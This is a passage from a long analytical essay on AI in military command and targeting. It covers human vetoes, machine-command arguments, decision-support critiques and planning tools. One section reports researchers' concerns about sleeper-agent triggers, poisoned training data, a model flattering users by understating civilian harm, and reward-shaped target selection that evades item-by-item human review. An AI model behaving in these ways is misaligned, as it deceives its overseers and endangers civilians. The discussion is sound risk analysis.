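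A veto also has to be usable. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published at the US National Defense University, says that the means of intervening must stay immediate and accessible, and that warnings must come early enough for a person to respond before the consequences occur. An operator who gets two seconds and a small symbol on a crowded screen cannot realistically use a veto.

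Chalmers considered letting the computer change the division of work as well, by giving each task to whichever side had more capacity at the moment. This could relieve a crew too busy to ask for help. But the operators would have to keep track of who was doing what while fighting the ship. As a compromise, the system could make particular types of decision on an operator's behalf, under conditions the operator had approved in advance.

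### Aegis and Phalanx

The US Navy already had something close to that compromise at sea. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes Aegis, which tracks threats and controls a ship's weapons, as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Phalanx, a close-in weapon system, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, meant to stop whatever gets past the ship's missiles. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists a close-in weapon system among the weapons on Aegis ships, so the same captain may have to set the rules for both.

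Both can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). They differ in how much opportunity they give a person to intervene.

Aegis crews can make many of their decisions beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' technical manuals, describes how they enter "doctrine", or stored instructions, into the combat system to select and adjust its automated reactions. For example, a crew might instruct the system to treat a contact as hostile if it is below a certain height, above a certain speed and heading for the ship. The specification also requires manuals to describe what the ship can and cannot do against air attack in automatic and semiautomatic modes.

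People still take part in the ordinary use of systems with these modes. NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining the US Navy's ships, says that Aegis compresses the steps from detection to engagement into seconds, but it still describes operators selecting the weapon. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic mode is for raids so large that they would overwhelm the operators. He classes Aegis as human-supervised because the crew activates the automatic mode, watches it and can quickly take back control. This supervision matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

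Phalanx has a range of only about a mile, which a missile at 700 metres a second covers in little more than two seconds. Nobody can usefully veto a shot in that time, so its automatic mode is level 7 in practice. That mode fits FGAN's exception almost exactly. The short range also limits the harm, since few innocent aircraft fly straight at a warship from a mile away.

Aegis can fire at aircraft many miles away, where airliners may be flying but the crew may also have time to intervene. Level 6 therefore suits its automatic mode better in most cases. If a captain lets it run at level 7 against distant aircraft, FGAN's exception for last-chance defence no longer clearly applies.

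A weapon's surroundings can matter more to its risk than how much it does by itself. Work describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Once in place, it could detect a hostile submarine and release a torpedo at it without further human decision. The risk to others was very low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could travel 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. They worried that it might attack the wrong targets, a risk that grew with the size of the area and the length of the search.

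### Ammunition and air strikes

Most military decisions allow hours or days, so automating parts of them needs a justification beyond the speed of incoming missiles. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) makes the case for automation in two kinds of staff work. It begins with Maven Smart System, an AI decision support system that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses for targeting. With it, 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

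With faster targeting, guns run out of ammunition sooner. Artillery units currently report their stocks and expected needs for the next 72 hours, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then check the figures, find out what is available up the supply chain and write an order by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want Maven to combine the stock figures with the fire plans it already holds and keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to review and send. Software like that used by parcel companies would then produce a delivery plan in minutes.

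American forces allow 72 hours to plan a day of air strikes, from the commander's guidance to the start of flying. Staff spend about 24 hours developing and ranking targets, 30 choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and 6 turning the plan into orders that specify details down to call signs and refuelling points. Some of these stages overlap. The target list closes 36 hours before flying begins, and a late change can force planners to move aircraft, tankers and escorts throughout the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, either Mikolic-Torreira or Probasco saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by having to wait three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets that had become urgent.

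They propose giving the machine different work at different stages, much as Parasuraman and colleagues recommended. Software would keep all the information on targets in one place. It would allocate aircraft in minutes. With human review, that step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Writing the orders would be almost automatic. But they think software is unlikely to be reliable at matching weapons to targets and planning the missions in detail, so experienced people would keep that work. The report opens with Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

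Neither of the proposed systems exists yet, so the savings are estimates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect more trouble from data than from software. In one of their examples, a program searching for aircraft to launch four long-range missiles finds two suitable jets and two available pilots. If the squadron keeps its pilots' qualifications in its own files, someone still has to call and ask whether those two pilots are qualified to fire that missile.

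The comparison with parcels works best when supplies are sufficient. If two artillery batteries need shells and there are only enough for one, the delivery plan determines which can keep firing, and perhaps whose infantry must fight without support. If aircraft are short, the allocation determines which targets to leave alone. An algorithm can make these choices only by using priorities that somebody gave it, perhaps weeks earlier for a different battle. Under NATO's classification, the shortage has turned a simple decision into a complex one, but the officer still sees a delivery plan and a button to approve it.

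### Who sorts the decisions

Under the middle view, somebody must therefore decide which class a decision belongs to and notice when the class changes. Chalmers gave the choice of mode to the operator, who knows the situation best. But he expected operators to need the most help when events had overwhelmed them, which is also when they are least able to judge what to hand over. Aegis crews can avoid this by entering their doctrine beforehand, but they must then foresee the situations in which it will apply. This makes the system brittle in the same way as the old expert systems, except that the crew now writes some of the rules.

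The U.S. directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Work points out that it does not require a human in the loop or even on the loop. Instead, it sets up a process through which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, its first major revision since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). This review process suits a weapon like LOCAAS, which officials can examine before anyone fields it. It is harder to apply to planning software that a headquarters can switch from approval to veto by changing a setting.

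There is also steady pressure to give the machine a larger share of decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that when leaders see how fast an aid handles information, they may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need. This could weaken human control and leave a force less able to cope if the system fails. But they say that speeding up a process rarely brings much operational benefit unless decision roles and human oversight change with it. So the reforms that would make the aid worthwhile also give commanders an opportunity to cut the time for judgement.

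Smaller crews have the same effect. Chalmers noted in 1998 that the American and British navies were studying how to run ships with fewer people. Frizell et al. (2024) expect highly autonomous warships where a few people conduct operations and make the key decisions. A captain on such a ship may be free to select manual mode but have too few people to fight that way. In that case, the navy will have made part of the decision years earlier, when it set the crew size.

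FGAN's limits rule out going beyond level 7, however short the time. But a headquarters could move all its routine planning from level 2 to level 6 without breaking them. A stricter rule could tie each grant of authority to a place, a type of target and a period, and have it lapse when any of these changed, so that somebody had to decide again. This could work fairly well for missile defence, where the ship can measure a contact's height, speed and direction. It would be harder to apply to supply, because nobody has a comparable way to measure when a delivery of shells becomes a decision about which unit gets to fight.

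## The case for letting machines command

A month after Tolk and Kunde said that an aid should support the commander without replacing him, an American air force officer published a paper about replacing him. McClure (2000), in *Technology and Command*, written at the Air War College in Alabama, expected battles to become too fast for any human commander. The view has gained prominent supporters since then, and their argument usually runs in four steps:

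1. The side that completes its decisions sooner gains an advantage.
2. People need at least several minutes to think through a complicated decision, however good their tools are.
3. Machines do not.
4. So a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

### Boyd's loop

The argument starts with John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the American doctrine that McClure quotes, observing means gathering reports from sensors and friendly units, and orienting means turning them into a picture of what is happening. The commander then decides and sends orders, and subordinates act on them. Their actions change the situation, and the loop starts again.

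Suppose one side takes ten minutes to complete a loop and the other takes an hour. By the time the slower side's order takes effect, its enemy may have acted six times, and the order fits a situation that no longer exists. McClure thought that if the gap grew large enough, the slower commander would see no connection between cause and effect, and nothing he tried would work.

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, say the advantage goes to whoever runs the loop "more skillfully and rapidly" than the enemy. Skill matters as well as speed because a headquarters that keeps misreading the battle gains little from deciding quickly.

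McClure cites evidence of human limits: the brain takes about a second to scan seven words and forgets most of them within thirty seconds. A staff can condense the information, but that takes time and loses detail. Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues (2015) estimate in *“Fixing” the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* that an experienced battalion staff needs about an hour to set up, play through and record one course of action. Their prototype simulated and assessed a 20-minute battalion fight within two minutes. They had no measurements of staffs working with and without it, so the comparison is rough.

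Smith and colleagues designed their software not to name a best course of action, so that officers would keep thinking critically. But if software shortens every step except the choice itself, that choice takes up a growing share of the total decision time. Advocates of machine command want to eliminate the time officers spend choosing as well.

### McClure's machine commander

McClure defined a machine commander as one that acts "not as an assistant, but as the decision maker and executor". He found American doctrine inconsistent about whether machines were allowed to command. The army's main manual described command as an expression of human will. But under a 1997 concept for joint operations, computers would replace human intervention in some cases, and some weapons would choose and attack targets themselves.

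He thought the armed forces were already buying the parts for such a machine. Combat simulations and air-planning software could supply its reasoning, and it could get its information from the same networks as human commanders. Senior officers would test it in regular wargames and retrain it when doctrine changed. A built-in "governor" would stop it from using too many resources or overloading the network, and a human supervisor would have a kill switch. If the enemy destroyed the machine, an identical copy could take over.

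Hardware was the smallest obstacle. McClure's example of a suitable computer weighed 105,000 pounds and cost $94 million. In 2026 Nichols, an American writer on military AI, was running dozens of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on six graphics cards and a stack of small desktop computers in his basement. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he says the agents search for underpriced computer parts even when he is unreachable.

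McClure also argued that machine command might reduce waste. Modern armies prefer to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. In experiments with flatter chains of command, however, troops used up scarce assets such as precision-guided weapons too quickly. A single commander directing everyone could ration these assets better, but no human could absorb all the information needed. A machine might be able to, which would be useful even in a fairly slow war.

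McClure described three choices for the United States. It could accept a limit on how fast its commanders operate and leave machine command to others. It could insist that "the human will always be in command" while a computer planned and ran the whole theatre of war, an arrangement he expected to cause numerous problems. Or it could recognize that some missions need machine command, the option he leaned towards.

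### Hyperwar

In 2017 the retired Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain took the idea further in their article "On Hyperwar". Husain was chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition (C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*, 2017), so he had a commercial interest in the subject. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop, as quoted by the American Security Project.

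In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, a book extract, Husain and Allen expect humans to give broad instructions while machines make thousands of individual decisions. They argue that because software is cheap to copy, an army could have an almost unlimited capacity to make decisions. It could bring many small drones together where the enemy is briefly weak, strike, and scatter them again. A small force that did this repeatedly could beat a much larger one.

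Some of their evidence about human weakness is shaky. They cite a well-known study of judges as evidence that a lack of glucose led to wrong rulings on appeals. Critics have since pointed out that the judges did not hear the cases in random order, which could explain much of the pattern in the rulings. Exhausted commanders do make mistakes, but the study is a poor guide to how many a machine would avoid.

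### Soldiers under a machine's direction

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect machines to command humans in combat. They compare this arrangement to a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body. Most people picture the human in charge, as in a centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body. Software is already better at mental work than robots are at walking through mud, clearing buildings or loading guns, so it is easier to replace the officer who picks the targets than the soldiers who carry the shells.

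Software already directs some civilian workers. In Amazon's warehouses, it tells people what to fetch and where to find it, and they could not locate the goods without it. Sparrow and Henschke expect something similar in infantry squads. An AI assistant that combines data from drones, satellites and helmet cameras will often have more information than the soldier it advises. A soldier who ignores it may endanger the rest of the squad, so its advice could in time become as binding as an order.

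They can also imagine an AI general, but they do not think current simulations are accurate enough to train one. Software gets good at wargames by playing them many times, so it can learn real command this way only if the simulation accurately represents weapons, units, terrain and local people.

The prospect of machines commanding soldiers troubles the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke. A machine may be unable to respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own, and there seems to be something wrong with letting it send them to their deaths. But human officers also use soldiers for purposes the soldiers did not choose. They argue that the case for machine command is strong if it wins battles and saves friendly lives, even if the objections remain.

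### What Washington says

American policy in 2026 calls for speed but not for a machine commander. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

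One passage says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour doesn't fully match what its users intend. This sounds like the advocates' argument, but it is mainly about adopting new technology quickly. For example, the memorandum calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of release. It neither requires a person to approve each military decision nor says that nobody needs to.

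The June launch announcement was more explicit. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents scan intelligence and present options within seconds, but the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This describes how the department intends to use the system, but it doesn't show how much thought a commander will give to an option that arrives in seconds.

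*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines for the planned command, which is a headquarters for autonomous weapons. Its name does not mean that a machine will run it.

Individuals go further than the policy. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the air force, said in July 2026 that once AI decides better than a person whom to kill, "let the AI do it". Deciding better is a higher bar than deciding faster. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* proposes moving the human to a supervisory position above Boyd's loop. Nichols would have commanders treat AI agents as subordinates, give them a mission and take responsibility for the risk.

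### What Beijing says

McClure wrote that a senior American officer considered automated command inevitable, but his endnote cites a Chinese major general, Wu Guoqing, in the collection *Chinese Views of Future Warfare*.

Chinese military publications have mostly taken a different position since. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". A keyword study of the newspaper, published by War on the Rocks, found a consistent message over the years that AI may generate and screen options but people make the final decision. In 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that AI models that flatter their users could corrupt command decisions, the South China Morning Post reported.

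"Humans plan and AI executes" nearly reverses the division of work in Agent Network, where software prepares the options and people decide whether to strike. Letting AI execute the plans could leave people with little control over the fighting itself. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that most Chinese writers expect humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control of machines in tactical combat. Iida (2022) describes a more even partnership in Chinese debates about future war, with AI and human officers sharing command.

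China has also built an AI commander. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it leads simulated forces in a laboratory at the National Defence University, and that China forbids AI to lead real ones. The public record gives little support to the fear that China is about to remove people from command, although the experiment could be preparation for a change of policy, and governments don't always publish their plans.

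### When the order takes longer to carry out than to choose

A faster decision shortens only part of Boyd's loop. If people take time D to decide, a machine takes time d, and carrying out the order takes time E, automation shortens the loop by

(D − d) / (D + E)

The times below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the task.

| Task | People decide in | Machine decides in | Carrying it out takes | Loop shortened by |
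| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelling a vehicle that has just stopped | 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 82% |
| Moving a brigade to another sector | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 24 hours | 24% |
| Stockpiling for an offensive | 7 days | 1 hour | 60 days | 10% |

McClure's own theory supports the same conclusion. He gave each battlefield a "characteristic time", the pace at which events on it unfold. For a platoon, it might be the time needed to cross a piece of ground. At higher levels of command, it might depend on a satellite's orbit or a weather front, and at the highest, on the seasons or on holy months, as in the Persian Gulf War. Commanders can keep control as long as their decision loop is shorter than the characteristic time. By that reasoning, a staff that takes a week to plan around a three-month rainy season is already fast enough.

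Political approval can be even slower. If an attack needs the consent of four allied governments, they will take just as long to approve a plan made in a minute as one made in a day.

Advocates can reply that lost time matters in slow wars too. General Franks had to wait days to strike urgent targets in Iraq, for reasons other than the aircraft's flying time. If a staff spends fewer hours planning, troops have more time to prepare, and a machine could redirect a brigade already on the road. Husain and Allen also expect the physical limits to ease, since robots need only energy and ammunition, though someone still has to bring both to the front.

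### From missile defence to a campaign

McClure had a good reason to trust machines with very fast decisions. Over short enough periods, weapons, people and even smoke move fairly predictably, so a machine that observes and corrects quickly can keep up with them. This is true of missile defence but not of campaign planning, where planners may wait months to learn whether a plan worked and may never find out why. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the speed argument only for decisions where attack is outpacing defence, and says that humans still add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

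The best reply is to have people choose the campaign's aims and machines make the many smaller decisions, each of which has quicker feedback. This would work better for routing convoys than for deciding how many soldiers to risk for a town, because that depends on what the town is worth to the campaign.

Competence at one task may not carry over to another, either. Nichols, who wants agents used in combat, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. He concludes that commanders should qualify agents on particular missions. If he is right, a commander can learn little about an agent's fitness to plan a campaign from its record in missile defence, and would need to test it separately.

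### Two fast systems

If both sides automate, neither gains the speed advantage that justified automating, and both have less time to correct mistakes. Suppose each side's system answers an attack with 10 per cent more force than it just faced. After 24 responses, the attacks are almost ten times as heavy (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). At one response an hour, this escalation takes a day, which gives the two governments time to talk, but at one response a second it takes only 24 seconds.

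McClure noticed a related danger in slow human commanders. He compared them to a pilot whose corrections come slightly too late, so each one makes the aircraft swing further until it crashes. His safeguard against a faulty machine was the kill switch, but he acknowledged that it works only if the supervisor has time to see the problem and act. Two fast systems reacting to each other could leave no time for that.

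Advocates answer that a governor could cap the response, and that a machine would obey the cap where frightened people might not. They also argue that refusing to automate does not slow the enemy down. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' warnings about fast, reckless enemy agents that may not have the same oversight. A navy's preference for human approval does not give its ships more time to respond when such a system attacks.

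That second answer is strong when missiles are already on their way. It is weaker for a decision to attack a headquarters or widen a war, where waiting may mean missing an opportunity but doesn't leave a ship undefended. Rivals might agree to keep people in those decisions, though they would struggle to check on each other. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but an army could switch its software from requiring human approval to acting automatically soon after they left.

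## The case that approving a recommendation is not deciding

An army that has a person approve every action may still have handed much of the decision to its software. This worries critics who study decision aids for targeting, the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets, and they think the name "decision support" hides the transfer. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, use the term because it is common. But they warn that words such as "support" and "assist" presuppose that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

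*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 think tank memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The person who approves a strike chooses from what the software has already selected, sorted and scored.

Some proposals would use software in a step that is itself called "decide". The US Army's targeting cycle is "decide, detect, deliver, assess", and Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* suggests using game-theory models and decision trees in the "decide" phase to help predict the enemy's courses of action and prioritize the available weapons.

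### From sensor data to signature

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. It returns a list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target.

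An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other launchers with munitions. When a report arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in the area. The revised option has a larger blast radius, so an officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

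The people in this example have plenty to do, but the software has shaped every choice they face. The memo doesn't list what the software did, so the right-hand column below adds it.

| Step | What people see | What the software has already determined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting | Nothing yet | Which intercepts, images and posts are relevant |
| Combining | One candidate site | That the voices, vehicles and posts concern the same unit |
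| Classifying | A label and a confidence level | What counts as a military vehicle, and how much doubt keeps a site off the list |
| Ranking | This site at the top | What makes one target matter more than another |
| Estimating harm | A number of likely casualties | Which buildings are occupied, and which effects of the blast to count |
| Proposing strikes | A few pairings of launcher and munition | How much risk to its own side's forces is worth taking to spare civilians |
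| Revising | A strike with a bigger bomb | Which alternatives to show, and whether waiting is one of them |
| Signing | Approve or refuse | Nothing further |

The row on proposing strikes contains a moral judgement. In the memo's example, the system minimises risk to both civilians and friendly forces, but those aims can conflict. A pilot who flies lower may see the site better but is easier to shoot down. Somebody has to decide how much danger to the pilot is acceptable, and the software has already applied an answer by the time the officer sees the options.

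Dorsey (2025) points out in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that the models used to estimate harm also often omit factors such as secondary explosions. An officer who sees "two casualties" cannot tell from the number whether it accounts for an explosion at the fuel store next door.

### Errors that a signature can't catch

An officer can examine a site on the list but has no way to examine one that the software left off. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which analysts at the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. The Maven software was correct 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in cloud or snow. At 60 per cent, four tanks in a column of ten would be missing or mislabelled. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the director of the agency that helps run Maven has said that its models match or exceed human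 performance. But even with a much better system, the officer who approves the list would not know what it had left out.

Confidence scores can mislead even when the software works as designed. Suppose a program searches the phone records of a million people for 500 couriers who carry messages for an armed group, and it flags 80 per cent of the couriers and only one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 400 couriers and about 1,000 other people, so fewer than three in ten of those flagged would be couriers, even though the program's accuracy sounds excellent.

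The US National Security Agency had a program of this kind, called Skynet, which reportedly analysed phone records from Pakistan. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, because his travel and calls resembled a courier's. He was meeting contacts for his reporting. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that some people call this a failure of the system, while others, including the agency, say the algorithm did what it was designed to do.

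Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe several faults that could affect a recommendation before anyone sees it. An enemy could corrupt the data used to train a model, feed it false sensor readings, or plant a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that stays dormant in tests and appears in response to a particular trigger. A model can also go wrong without an enemy's help. It may recommend escalation because it optimises for the battle without accounting for the politics, or understate civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments with leading AI models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they could plausibly occur in military operations.

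One of its examples poses a particular problem for relying on human approval. Because of how its developers rewarded it, a system learns to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more. Every entry on its list is a genuine military target, and a conscientious officer would approve each one. Checking the entries one at a time will never reveal the fault, because the fault is that more important targets were left off the list.

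The memo also lists weaknesses in the users, who may trust the output too much, accept whatever fits their expectations, or gradually lose the skill to do the analysis themselves. Experiments on automation bias measure how often people trust the output too much.

### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" outside the armed forces. They use "humanwashing" to mean citing a nominal human role to make an AI decision system sound safe, and compare it to greenwashing.

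They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In the control of a remote robot, sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back to the machine, so the operator is part of a circuit. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" is offering only information, and usually doesn't expect you to act on it. Calling someone a "human in the loop" can suggest that they control a system when they are only kept informed about it.

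Organisations can also gain from ambiguity about whether a person or a system made a decision. Under European data protection law, some rights to an explanation apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. Adding a person to the process, however little that person does, may remove those rights.

Wilson and colleagues' argument is too strong if applied literally to targeting. They say decision systems have no return path, but analysts assess the damage after a strike and can feed the result into the next target list. Their practical advice still holds, which is to ask what effect the person has, and what evidence there is for it, when someone mentions a human in the loop.

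A headquarters could test whether officers are judging recommendations or only approving them by slipping known bad targets into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. Counting refusals in normal use would not be enough, because officers who reject one recommendation in a hundred may be careless, or the other 99 may be sound. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly want developers and armed forces to audit the quality of human involvement as well as the software.

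### The moral crumple zone

If a bad recommendation gets through, the person who signed it is the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline, although managers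 had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks and cut corners on valve tests.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that public blame fell on them rather than on the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

The same could happen to an officer who approves a strike on what turns out to be a clinic. An inquiry would quickly find the officer's signature, but it would take longer to find the engineer who set the threshold for relevant data, or the official who bought the system without testing it on that kind of town. In one way, the officer would be harder to defend than the operators in Pennsylvania. They were blamed for overriding an automatic system, whereas the officer would be blamed for failing to override one despite having the power to refuse.

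The idea fits a junior analyst better than a commander. Commanders have always answered for things they did not personally control, including their subordinates' mistakes. They also choose how far and how fast to rely on an aid, so it is fair to blame them for that choice. But blaming an analyst who had a minute to check a machine's summary of a thousand reports mostly protects whoever set up the process.

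### Human staffs filter too

Defenders of these systems reply that no commander has ever worked from raw data. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If choosing from a prepared list is not deciding, commanders stopped deciding long before they had computers. Human staffs also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

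Software can also help staff find information they would otherwise miss. Reports from aid workers and journalists often arrive as documents, photographs and videos, too many for people to review during a fast targeting cycle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, that can search this material for signs of civilians.

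Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may attack at once, but a decision aid that makes the same mistake harms nobody unless a person believes its recommendation and acts on it.

This reply defeats the simplest version of the critics' argument, because a narrowed choice can still be a decision. The test is whether the person had enough time and information to discover that the recommendation was wrong. Blanchard and Bruun suggest much the same standard when they say that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard bad outputs.

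A decision support system is only partly comparable to a human staff, because a staff contains several people who may notice different things. Suppose three analysts each overlook signs of civilians at a site one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three overlook the signs one time in 125 (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three rely on one software summary that omits the signs one time in five, they all miss them one time in five. Real analysts share reports and assumptions, so their errors are never fully independent, but replacing their separate readings with one summary removes whatever independence they had.

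When a commander questions a recommendation, a staff officer can admit to having guessed. A language model will probably give a fluent answer, but Probasco and Toner's group warned that the answer may have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation.

### Restricting the systems

Some critics conclude that armed forces should limit where they use these aids. Nadibaidze and colleagues think current military trends make a general limit on targeting speed challenging or even unrealistic, but that limits must apply in some settings, especially cities. They also report that some people would let software identify objects for humans to check, but think it unsafe for software to nominate targets. Others see no inherent problem with nomination because staffs "will (and must) always vet and validate targets, regardless of the nomination source".

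In practice, identifying possible targets is hard to separate from nominating them. Software that ranks the vehicles it has found by importance has nominated the top one, even if the display labels it something else.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not ask for a ban. They make four recommendations to the Pentagon:

1. Extend its directive on autonomous weapons, which does not cover decision aids, and make a named person accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. People would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, with readable logs and legal reviews of the systems.
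2. Pay for research into testing, security against tampering, and ways to detect a model that departs from its operators' intent.
3. Set purchasing standards for reliability and for how well people can monitor a system.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways these systems fail.

The requirement to review every target would probably restrict use of the system more than it first appears. If each target goes through three ten-minute reviews, 60 targets take 30 hours of work, or an hour and a half for each member of a 20-person team. A thousand targets would take each member 25 hours. An armed force that followed the rule would have to add people or strike fewer targets.

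Without that time, making a named person accountable could create the crumple zone that Elish describes, so the recommendation works only with both parts.

### Giving people something to decide

Other critics would redesign the aids so that the person does some of the thinking, for example by having the software find faults in a plan the user has made. If a staff drew a route over the northern bridge, the aid might warn that the second battalion will run out of fuel six kilometres short and that the bridge may not carry its tanks, but it would not suggest a route of its own. Tolk and Kunde had already imagined a commander using an aid to check a decision in this way.

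In medicine, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied similar aids for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With one prototype, a doctor selected a treatment plan and then saw the patient's predicted risk of needing a further drug under that plan, and how often doctors had chosen that plan for similar patients. Across interviews with six intensive-care teams and trials with 25 physicians, different kinds of information affected reasoning in different ways, such as by helping doctors resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study examined how the doctors reasoned and what they found useful. It doesn't show whether patients would have done better, or whether officers under fire would respond as the doctors did.

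Another design shows the evidence against a recommendation. Beside the proposed target, the screen might show that the satellite image is nine days old, that two of the five sources repeat the same social media post, and that a school nearby has reopened. This helps only if the software has data on the school. If the system missed the school when estimating harm, it will also miss it when listing objections, so the objections should come from separate data or a separate team.

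An aid can also withhold its label until the analyst has recorded what is in the image and how certain that is. If the label differs from the analyst's judgement, a second analyst looks at the image. This guards against blind acceptance and preserves some of the independence that a shared summary destroys, but it takes time. It also risks wasting good advice, since Sivaraman and colleagues note that advice may fail to influence experts who have already made up their minds.

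These designs suit choices that a person could make unaided, such as which plan to follow or whether a target is worth the danger to civilians. They are less useful for searching surveillance data. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video, which would take one analyst about 2,000 working years to watch. Nobody can form a judgement about all of that first, but people could check a random sample of what the software discarded. Checking one hour in every thousand would take about 4,000 hours, or five weeks' work for 20 analysts, and would give the commander an estimate of how much the target list leaves out.

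## Do machines now plan as well as staffs

The engineers who wanted decision aids only to inform commanders assumed that people handle unfamiliar situations better than machines do. If that is no longer true, the engineers have lost one of their main reasons for leaving complex decisions to people. The American armed forces have compared machine-made plans with staff-made ones several times over more than twenty years, and the machine-made plans have usually been about as good. But in most of these comparisons, a person had worked out what the problem was before the machine began.

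### CADET

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, or CADET, was a planning program that the US Army began funding in the late 1990s. An officer entered a sketch of a course of action with perhaps 2 to 20 main tasks, such as one battalion seizing a hill while another attacked an enemy company. CADET broke these into as many as 500 smaller actions, assigned units and routes to them, estimated losses and fuel use, predicted how the enemy might react, and planned responses. This took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The output was a synchronization matrix, a large grid with time across the top and functions such as movement, intelligence and supply down the side.

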